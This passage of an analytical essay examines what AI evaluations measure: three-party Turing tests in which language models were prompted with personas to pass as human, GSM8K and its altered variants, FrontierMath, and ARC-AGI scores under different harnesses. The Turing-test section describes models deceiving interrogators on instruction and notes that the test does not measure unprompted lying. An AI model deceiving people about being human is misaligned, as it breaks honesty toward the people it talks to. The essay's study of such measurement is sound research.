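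The machines were three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen prompted every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it the rules of the game and some recent news. In a longer "persona" prompt, they also told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this prompt because it had done best of five in an exploratory study. They delayed the machines' messages according to length.

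The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

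### Passing as a failure to find a difference

Under Jones and Bergen's rule, a machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance at picking out the person. Experimenters usually try to show a difference, but here the machine passes when they fail to find one, and a bad experiment can miss a difference that exists. If bored interrogators clicked at random, every machine would score about 50%.

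Interrogators in both groups picked ELIZA as the human significantly less than half the time, so they were not all guessing. If they could not have told even ELIZA from a person, their failure to spot GPT-4.5 would mean little.

The check does not show that the experiment could detect a small difference. Interrogators recruited through Prolific picked GPT-4.5 without the persona as the human in 32 of 76 games, or 42%. With 76 games, a rate has to be about 9 percentage points below 50% to be significantly lower, so the model technically passed in that group. With twice as many games, the margin would be about 7 points, and the same 42% would have been a fail. LLaMa's 45% among undergraduates is also uncertain, since 49 wins in 108 games are compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%.

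GPT-4.5 with the persona avoids this problem because its rate was significantly above 50% in both groups. But this means interrogators could distinguish it from people, since anyone who reversed all their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) argues that a machine should never beat people at this game, and that a rate above 50% is a sign of a badly run experiment. Jones and Bergen point out that if two real people competed, one might also come across as more human than the other. That seems a fair defence of the result as a pass, though it doesn't explain which qualities made GPT-4.5 seem more human than the people it beat.

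The three-party format was a response to a weakness in earlier work. In Jones and Bergen's *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each interrogator spoke to a single witness and judged whether it was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, which was no different from chance, and ELIZA 22% of the time. But they judged real people to be human 67% of the time, significantly more often than GPT-4. Despite the paper's title, interrogators as a group therefore did respond differently to people and to GPT-4. The three-party game compares the two directly, because a verdict for the machine is always a verdict against a person.

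### What the prompt added

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's rate from 36% to 73% without changing the model. This is consistent with the claim that GPT-4.5 *can* pass, since on Harding and Sharadin's analysis reliable success under one prompt is enough. Jones and Bergen similarly observe that ELIZA also runs on instructions people wrote, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially because its replies would reveal that it is an AI.

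The persona prompt mostly gave GPT-4.5 a way of writing. If the model had improved because someone told it to check its reasoning, the higher rate might be evidence of its intelligence. In an earlier public online version of the game, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6% to 49.7% depending on the prompt. The best prompt went further than GPT-4.5's and told the model to be bad at maths, not very knowledgeable and careless about spelling. In small comparisons that varied only how many spelling and grammar mistakes the prompt asked for, more mistakes generally went with more success, which would be strange if the game tested intelligence.

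GPT-4o's result supports the same conclusion. Interrogators judged it to be human 21% of the time when it had no persona, which was no better than ELIZA. If the game measured intelligence, GPT-4o should have scored far higher. But in a two-party experiment by Jones, Bergen and other colleagues, interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time, so the 21% is a poor measure of what it could do. ELIZA won some of its games because interrogators found it sarcastic or rude and did not expect that from an AI.

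The evidence is mixed on whether the model matters once it has a good prompt. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 scored 49.7% with its best prompt, while the older GPT-3.5 scored only 14% with the same prompt, though in just 28 games. In the 2024 experiment, the two models again shared a prompt, and GPT-4 scored 54% and GPT-3.5 50%. The researchers had predicted that GPT-4 would do better, but the difference was not significant.

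### Would better questioning restore the test?

A defender of Turing could say that these interrogators used their questions poorly. They made small talk in 61% of the games in the 2025 experiments and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Turing's own sample questions were a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. Perhaps a longer game or a more demanding interrogator would expose the machine.

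Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time in their third experiment, in which 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, each lasting 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before, and both language models still passed. LLaMa, the only language model in both versions, had scored 65% with Prolific participants in the shorter games. A defender would expect a drop, but this one is small enough to be due to chance.

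Rahimov and colleagues compared two versions of the game that differed in more than length. In the simple version, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, the participant took a short quiz on the instructions, then chatted with a person and a machine at once for five minutes. The participant and the human partner both earned a bonus if the participant identified the partners correctly. An off-the-shelf model passed the simple version and failed the enhanced one. Incentives may well matter, and Jones and Bergen offered no bonus for correct verdicts. But the two versions differed in so many ways that we can't tell from the comparison which change made the model fail.

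The strongest negative result comes from Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*. They removed the time limit and recruited interrogators without expertise in computing, as Turing had suggested in 1952. Across 37 games, only one participant mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the human. The games typically ran past five minutes, and the researchers suggest that short limits may explain other teams' positive results. However, GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5. The researchers also describe an experiment by Restrepo Echavarría in which interrogators caught ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games that lasted only seven minutes. Since a similar model failed so often in short games, the model or its prompt may explain the negative result better than the lack of a time limit does.

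A newer model did much better without a time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the game in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, the newest model in any of these experiments. They expected it to fail because Finnish is relatively scarce in training data and its spoken form differs markedly from its written one. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. The researchers described the experiment to the model and had it write its own persona prompt, which called for hesitations, forgotten details and no lists. Bergen had said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the earlier models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. ChatGPT 5.2 could apparently do both, at least when asked to do each separately.

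The Finnish result is less secure than it sounds, because there were only 36 games and no weak machine like ELIZA to check that the judges could catch one. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but each participant was judge and witness at the same time, and the median judge asked only five questions. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that the model could match it, which removed one possible clue.

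None of these experiments used interrogators chosen for their expertise in AI or psychology. Jones and Bergen list expert interrogators and games of an hour or more as future work. In their three-party experiments, people who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. Segersven and Henttonen describe the closest thing to expert questioning, a 2025 game among rock climbers. The model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This fits French's argument that a machine's lack of lived experience would give it away, although questions about human experiences were among the least effective in Jones and Bergen's games.

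Harder questioning would certainly make the game harder to pass, but it might not make the game a test of intelligence again. One of the most accurate reasons interrogators gave for judging a witness to be human was that the witness didn't know something any AI should know. A model questioned by an expert who set difficult problems would still have to hide some of its ability, as Turing expected of a machine asked to do sums.

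### Which property fits the results

The score is a poor measure of general intelligence. Interrogators rarely tested reasoning, so the score under-represents it, and slang and spelling mistakes raised the score even though they have little to do with intelligence. Jones and Bergen argue that although superficial faults can make a machine lose, the models could not have won by tricks alone, because each game compares a machine directly with a person.

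This does not follow if interrogators rely on superficial cues. In the Finnish games, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of humanity in 23 rounds of questioning. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. In one round, the machine gave generic advice to its ten-year-old self in casual Finnish, while the person gave more specific advice, including to buy Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the machine for the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb. A model still has to give relevant replies to get that far, but its style can then decide the verdict.

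Deception is a better candidate, and Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models. But the model tells only one lie, on instruction, to someone who already suspects it, so the game does not measure whether a model would lie unprompted or could sustain a different lie. Both prompts told GPT-4.5 to pass as human, so the jump from 36% to 73% reflects a better disguise rather than a different goal.

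Humanlike style fits most of the facts, but GPT-4.5 cannot have been more human than the humans. Jones and Bergen suggest that a witness wins by matching the interrogator's idea of a human and departing from their idea of an AI. This would explain why slang helped and why a rude ELIZA won some games. It also means that scores could change without any change in the models, as people learn that chatbots can use slang and omit punctuation.

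Jones and Bergen propose that the game at its core measures substitutability, or whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. The results are good evidence of substitutability in short text chats between strangers, since that is close to what the experiment tested. Jones and Bergen also suggest that the models could undetectably take over parts of jobs that involve brief conversations. This prediction goes beyond the test, so it needs criterion evidence. The interrogators only wanted to work out what the witnesses were, whereas a customer wants a refund or a correct answer. Testing the prediction would require putting a model in a person's place in such a job and checking whether customers noticed and whether they got what they wanted.

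## Mathematics benchmarks and the claim to measure reasoning

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021, and it became a standard test of whether language models can reason about mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) present it as a way to probe "informal reasoning ability". It has about 8,500 word problems, roughly 1,000 of them in the test set. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, but only the final answer is graded. A bright middle school student should be able to solve them all.

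### One problem and its stored answer

In one of the paper's sample problems, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people, including herself. Half of them have 3 sodas each, two have 4 each and one has 5. How many sodas are left over? The six people drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 sodas, which leaves 14. But the stored answer is 11, because the written solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk. Scoring on this item therefore penalises correct reasoning and rewards memorising the stored answer.

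Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the problems contain serious errors, so the one about Tina's sodas is unusual. But a model can reach a correct stored answer without multi-step reasoning. Its training data may have included the problem, or its mistakes may cancel out. The training data may also have included hundreds of problems with the same structure, so that the model only puts new numbers into a familiar solution. This last case is hard to classify, since a pupil who recognises a type of problem and applies the right method is arguably reasoning.

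Training on problems like those in a benchmark can raise the score a great deal. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their early results that a model trained on GSM8K's training problems would need about 10¹⁶ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to solve 80% of the test. Their largest model had 175 billion. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) trained a model with only 1.3 billion parameters on artificial problems in the style of GSM8K. The model's score rose from 44.6% to 68.2%, and it passed 80% with the help of a second model that chose among its answers. The score doesn't show whether the training taught the model to reason about word problems in general or taught it the stock solutions that this benchmark rewards.

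Some evidence also supports GSM8K. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to give the answer directly, without intermediate steps, its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. This drop would be surprising if the model had mostly been remembering answers. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, and object mainly when people treat the result as a measure of "logical reasoning".

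### New problems of the same kind

One way to check for memorised answers is to test models on new problems. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems that imitate GSM8K, and kept it private.

A lower score on the new set would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the researchers checked whether they were. People asked to pick the one new problem out of a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other volunteers solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 GSM8K problems, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication, and so could not have trained on it, scored about the same on both sets.

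Some later models did worse on the new problems than on GSM8K, by as much as 8%. The Phi and Mistral models did worse at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of about .6), which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. But the most capable models of the time showed little or no gap. Even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated its score, but memorisation could not explain most of its success.

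GSM1k tests for memory of particular problems. A model that had learned stock solutions to school word problems would still do well on it, because the new problems are of the same kind.

### Changing names and numbers

Another method changes details of a problem that shouldn't matter while keeping the reasoning the same, much as Harding and Sharadin suggest for testing whether a model is really adding. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models. For 21 of them, the score on the original problems was towards the top of the range of scores on the altered sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The researchers, most of them at Apple, hypothesised that current models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead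 try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

The conclusion went well beyond the evidence. If a model translates a story into the right sums but adds wrongly, it has failed at arithmetic, and whether that counts as a failure of reasoning depends on how the word is defined. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that one published template used larger numbers than the original problem, which involved 62 toys, while the template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Using a separate test of addition, the post estimates that Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, would get all three sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% if the numbers were closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points on GSM-Symbolic. However, the estimate covers only one template,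 and for a second model the same change in numbers made only a 0.8-point difference.

The original scores also come from just 100 problems. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, which is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 93%. Its average on the altered problems falls within that range.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment with 20 of the models. After accounting for the fact that 50 versions of one problem are not independent, they found a statistically significant change in only 8 models. They also confirmed that the altered problems contain larger numbers overall, and when they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant in half of these cases. For five of the eight models, the change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats. A test with 100 templates can miss a real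 drop, but arithmetic and prompt format explain so much of the pattern that it no longer seems reasonable to attribute all of it to a general inability to reason.

Later models lose less accuracy on these altered problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems. The model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered versions. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.1 and found drops of about 0.5 to 3.5 points on GSM-Symbolic.

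Singh and colleagues then rewrote the stories as well, for example by turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, while keeping the calculation the same. When they combined this with GSM-Symbolic's new names and numbers, most models scored 7 to 11 points lower than on the original GSM8K. However, their procedure discarded many rewritten problems that three other models had all solved, because these might be too easy, and kept every problem that at least one of the three got wrong. Some of the drop may therefore come from selecting harder problems, so the 7 to 11 points probably overstate the effect of changing the story.

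### Adding an irrelevant clause

The most widely quoted result in *GSM-Symbolic* came from a variant called GSM-NoOp, in which the researchers added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for the worst affected and from 94.9% to 63.0% for GPT-4o.

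*GSM-Symbolic* takes this as evidence that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. But people who write word problems seldom mention a number for no reason, and a solver who knows this might guess that the small kiwis are meant to affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested this explanation. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 distracting clauses and GPT-5.5 judge whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 passed. One of the rejected clauses said that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as 2-pointers, which plausibly changes his total.

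With all the clauses included, the drop was about as large as the one Apple found. With only the 117 approved clauses, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Apple had also tested GPT-4o, so the model's large drop in 2024 may have been due mostly to badly written questions.

The result isn't conclusive. A clause that one language model easily recognises as irrelevant is probably easy for other models to ignore, so the audit may have removed the items that would have exposed a weakness. When Opus did the judging, it disagreed with GPT-5.5 about many of the clauses and kept 36%, but the drop still disappeared. The kiwi example is also hard to excuse as ambiguous, since a small kiwi is still a kiwi. GSM-NoOp probably measured a mixture of poor reasoning and reasonable guesses about what the questioner meant,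 but nobody can say how much of each without the original items.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In 2025 an Apple team that included several of the same researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues). They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A program checked every move. The models coped with small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that point they also wrote less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't prevent the collapse.

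Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), argued that the scoring explained much of this. The shortest solution for *n* discs has

2ⁿ − 1 moves,

which is 1,023 moves for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15. A model can produce only so much text in one answer, and some models said that they were cutting the list short. Asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, models could write one. Another of the puzzles, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution for six or more pairs in a boat that holds three. The experiment had included such cases and counted them as failures.

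Even without an output limit, all-or-nothing scoring makes success rates collapse as the puzzle gets longer. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its slips are independent. With the same grasp of the puzzle in both cases, it would complete the 10-disc version without error about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³) and the 12-disc version, which takes 4,095 moves, less than 2% of the time.

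The reply does not explain why some models failed on Tower of Hanoi puzzles whose full solutions would have fitted comfortably within their output limits, or why the amount of working shrank. The models probably did have trouble carrying out long procedures reliably. But to interpret a low score as showing that a model cannot reason, experimenters need the same evidence as they would to interpret a high score as showing that it can. They have to show that the items are solvable, that the model had room to answer, and that a model able to reason would have passed.

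### From school problems to research mathematics

FrontierMath, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is much harder than GSM8K. Mathematicians wrote its problems, and the hardest group, Tier 4, is meant to approach the difficulty of research. As with GSM8K, a program checks the final answer and nobody marks the argument. Epoch AI's 2026 update corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the low scores that earlier models received may have been partly due to errors in the benchmark.

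OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 set. In a run with a fixed budget, it also solved 2 of 68 open Erdős problems, questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed and that nobody was known to have answered. The two figures measure different things, because every FrontierMath problem has an answer that its author already knew, whereas some of the 68 open problems may be beyond any existing method. A model could have great mathematical ability and still solve only 3% of such problems, and a larger budget might have raised that rate.

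A new proof nearly refutes the view that models only repeat memorised answers, provided that the answer wasn't already in an overlooked paper. GSM1k had already made this view hard to defend for school problems. The claim in *GSM-Symbolic* that models reproduce reasoning steps from their training data is harder to refute, because a new proof can combine old steps. If the claim means that models will fail when a problem needs an unfamiliar combination of steps, then success on research problems is strong evidence against it. If it allows any combination of steps, it no longer predicts a failure that could be tested for, and it also describes much of what human mathematicians do.

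The narrower sceptical claims have held up better. Contamination inflated the scores of particular models, and a model may still get an easy problem wrong when the story around it changes. Two new proofs show that a model can do something remarkable, but they are little evidence of how reliably it handles an ordinary calculation.

It is therefore doubtful that GSM8K and FrontierMath measure a single construct called mathematical reasoning. GSM8K requires a model to turn everyday English into a few arithmetic steps. FrontierMath requires advanced knowledge and long technical calculations, and knowing the right theorem may save a model much of the reasoning. Convergent evidence that the two tests measure the same construct is hard to collect, because few models fall in the range where both tests could tell them apart. The models of 2021 would have scored almost nothing on FrontierMath, and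 the leading models of 2026 score so close to the maximum on GSM8K that differences between them could easily be noise or errors in the answer key.

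## ARC-AGI and the claim to measure general intelligence

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles based on an explicit definition of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence*, by the AI researcher François Chollet (2019), introduced both the definition and the puzzles. The original set is now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has released two successors. Critics can compare ARC scores directly with Chollet's definition, whereas critics of GSM8K had to argue about what "reasoning" meant before they could say whether the score measured it.

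### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet argues that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge of a task into the system, as IBM did with its chess computer Deep Blue, or by giving the system enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, had trained on 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, weaker players found reliable ways to beat it within days.

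He therefore defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to what it already knew and how much practice it had. In outline:

intelligence = average over tasks of [(skill × generalization difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the share of the solution that a system starts with, and experience is the new, relevant information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is roughly how far the test situations go beyond the ones it practised on. As an invented example, suppose two systems reach the same skill at a new game, and each starts with a tenth of the solution. The first needs experience equal to another two-tenths, and the second needs five-tenths. Other things being equal, the first is twice as intelligent on that game, because its priors and experience add up to 0.3 and the second's add up to 0.6.

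Chollet doesn't present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Even a perfect measure of learning efficiency might therefore miss part of what people call general intelligence.

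### How the puzzles hold priors and experience fixed

Each ARC puzzle has about three demonstrations, which show an input grid and the output grid it turns into. The solver has to work out the rule, then produce the output for a new input, correct in every cell. In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red object moves towards a blue one until they touch. Here is a simplified version with a single row, in which 2 stands for red, 1 for blue and 0 for an empty cell:

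- First demonstration: 2 0 0 0 1 becomes 0 0 0 2 1
- Second demonstration: 1 0 0 2 0 becomes 1 2 0 0 0
- Test: 0 1 0 0 2 becomes ?

After the first demonstration, the rule could be "move red to the right" or "move red three cells". In the second, red moves two cells to the left, so neither rule fits. If the rule is instead that red moves until it touches blue, the answer is 0 1 2 0 0.

To hold priors fixed, Chollet built the puzzles only from ideas that, according to one theory in developmental psychology, people are born with, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. The puzzles involve no language or cultural symbols such as arrows. To hold experience fixed, he gave only a few demonstrations, made every puzzle different, and kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them. If all test-takers have the same priors and experience,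 the formula's denominator is the same for everyone, and the share of puzzles solved should rank them by intelligence.

### What the score leaves out

The ranking fails if some test-takers have had more practice than others. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an easy way to give a model that practice. The model invents puzzles in the ARC style and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning, with the process repeated millions of times. A private test set doesn't prevent this if the private puzzles resemble the public ones. The foundation believes something like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not it was intended. It found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's number for each colour in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had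 trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

Chollet pointed out other gaps in 2019. ARC doesn't measure how much generalization each puzzle requires, and he wrote that "test validity is not established", meaning that nobody had checked whether scores predict performance outside the test. He was optimistic because similar tests predict people's success at many mental tasks. But his own argument about chess weakens this reasoning. People need planning and memory to play chess well, so researchers expected a champion chess program to have them too. Deep Blue won without them. Chollet acknowledged that a program might likewise solve ARC by a shortcut that people don't use.

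The score also doesn't measure cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and takes this to support Chollet's view of intelligence. However, his formula is based on information, not cost. He mentions computing efficiency only as a possible addition, so a very expensive system could still be highly intelligent by his definition.

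Another objection is that the benchmark covers only one kind of puzzle, while the definition covers a range of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude at that class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Adding more puzzles of the same kind would not fix this under-representation.

### Correct grids from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. In the red and blue puzzle, "the larger number moves until it touches the smaller one" gives the same answer as the intended rule, but it would fail if somebody swapped the colour codes.

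*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), by Beger, Yi and colleagues including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier ARC-style puzzles, each built around one concept such as "inside and outside". To find out which rules the models were using, the researchers had them give both the output grid and the rule in words. They then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the demonstrations, or wrong. In the tests below, the models could run Python code, while the human participants saw only images.

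| | Correct grids, text | Share of those with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 27.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 27.6% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 18.6% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | not tested | 7.3% (from images) | 73% | not comparable |

In one puzzle given as text, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and return the one with the second-smallest code number, which happened to give the correct grid. When puzzles were given as images, models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place. Text scores therefore overstated how well the models grasped the intended concepts, and image scores understated it.

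The stated rules are imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. They matched the grids in over 90% of cases, but a model could state a rule that it did not use to produce the grid. When the researchers ran 48 of the puzzles three times, only a little over half of the rules got the same classification every time.

People also solve puzzles by unintended rules. They did so less often here, but the researchers couldn't classify 18.8% of the rules behind people's correct grids. If all of those were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That seems unlikely, but the size of the gap is uncertain. People might also use numerical shortcuts if they saw digits instead of colours, which nobody has tested. Beger and colleagues rightly answer that they are questioning whether a high score shows humanlike abstraction, and that it doesn't, whatever people would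 do with digits. Still, the text format may be partly to blame, because writing colours as digits creates numerical patterns that the puzzle's designer never intended.

Their preliminary test of a newer model, GPT-5.2, supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&", its accuracy fell substantially on the public puzzles of both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. As with the altered versions of GSM8K, the change should not have affected accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles, although models may simply handle grids of digits better than grids of punctuation.

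Under Chollet's definition, an unintended rule matters mainly for whether it keeps working on new inputs. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test inputs. The best of the openly available models tested got 63% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of puzzles. Unreliable copying of a grid could explain some of the failures, as it could in the long Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Still, on a test with only one or two inputs per puzzle, a model can get credit for rules it can't apply consistently.

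### What the later versions changed

The first version of ARC-AGI went largely unsolved for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved roughly 20% of the private puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, run at its high-effort setting, scored 88% on a different hidden set. People averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, which were somewhat easier than the private ones.

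ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required solvers to apply several rules at once or in sequence, so that a quick search or a single insight would not be enough. A typical puzzle took people about 300 seconds, up from 30. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so it has to find them out by acting. The foundation made the hidden games deliberately different from the public ones, to make training on lookalikes less useful. It also scores how efficiently a player learns. The score for each level is

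(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25%, and if it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that finished only the first level, as efficiently as people do, would get 6.7%. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% overall, so it must have failed at nearly everything.

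This version captures more of the 2019 definition, because the number of actions is a rough measure of experience. But it counts only experience within the game, so a model that had already practised on a thousand similar games would look like a fast learner, as would an experienced gamer.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026, the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard score came from the maximum reasoning setting and the Provider Adapter score from a lower one. At the maximum setting, the model scored 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness.

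The harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, which OpenAI calls compaction. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had argued for this change, objecting that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. After OpenAI fixed both problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

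At Astra's launch, OpenAI claimed that the model had reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize agreed that the result was a major advance and reported that, with the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But it declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the widespread comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

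TNW also argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system and not to the model. This is partly right, since the model could hardly play without memory between turns. But the 62.7% also belongs to an assembled system. The foundation had promised in its launch paper that official scores would not use a harness, yet it still had to decide what the model would see on each turn, and a rule that carries notes forward and drops hidden reasoning is also a harness.

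What the harness contributes seems to matter more than whether there is one. In early tests, a harness that researchers designed around a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. That harness contained human strategy, so much of the credit belongs to its designers. The Provider Adapter contains no strategy for these games. It returns the model's own earlier thinking, and human players also kept theirs between moves. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some suitable conditions, so it seems fair to say Astra can learn these games when it has a working memory. The 62.7% score measures a slightly different ability, which includes choosing what to write down.

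This explanation is incomplete, however. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. There should have been little reasoning to preserve, so the handling of the conversation probably accounts for much of the difference. The preserved reasoning is also hidden from the foundation, so outsiders can't easily check it.

People can solve "100%" of the games in the sense that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who failed to complete that level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If so, even a score of 62.7% on the harder hidden games is probably better than a typical person's first attempt.

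### Refining the measure or moving the goal

The foundation has a good case that each new version refined the measure. Chollet listed ARC's weaknesses in 2019, when no program came close to solving it. He suggested letting the solver ask for new inputs and counting how much feedback it needed, which he called "a more direct measure of intelligence". ARC-AGI-3 does something similar. Its designers also had independent reasons to separate the hidden games from the public ones and to penalize blind trial and error. These changes would have improved the test even if every model had failed the earlier versions.

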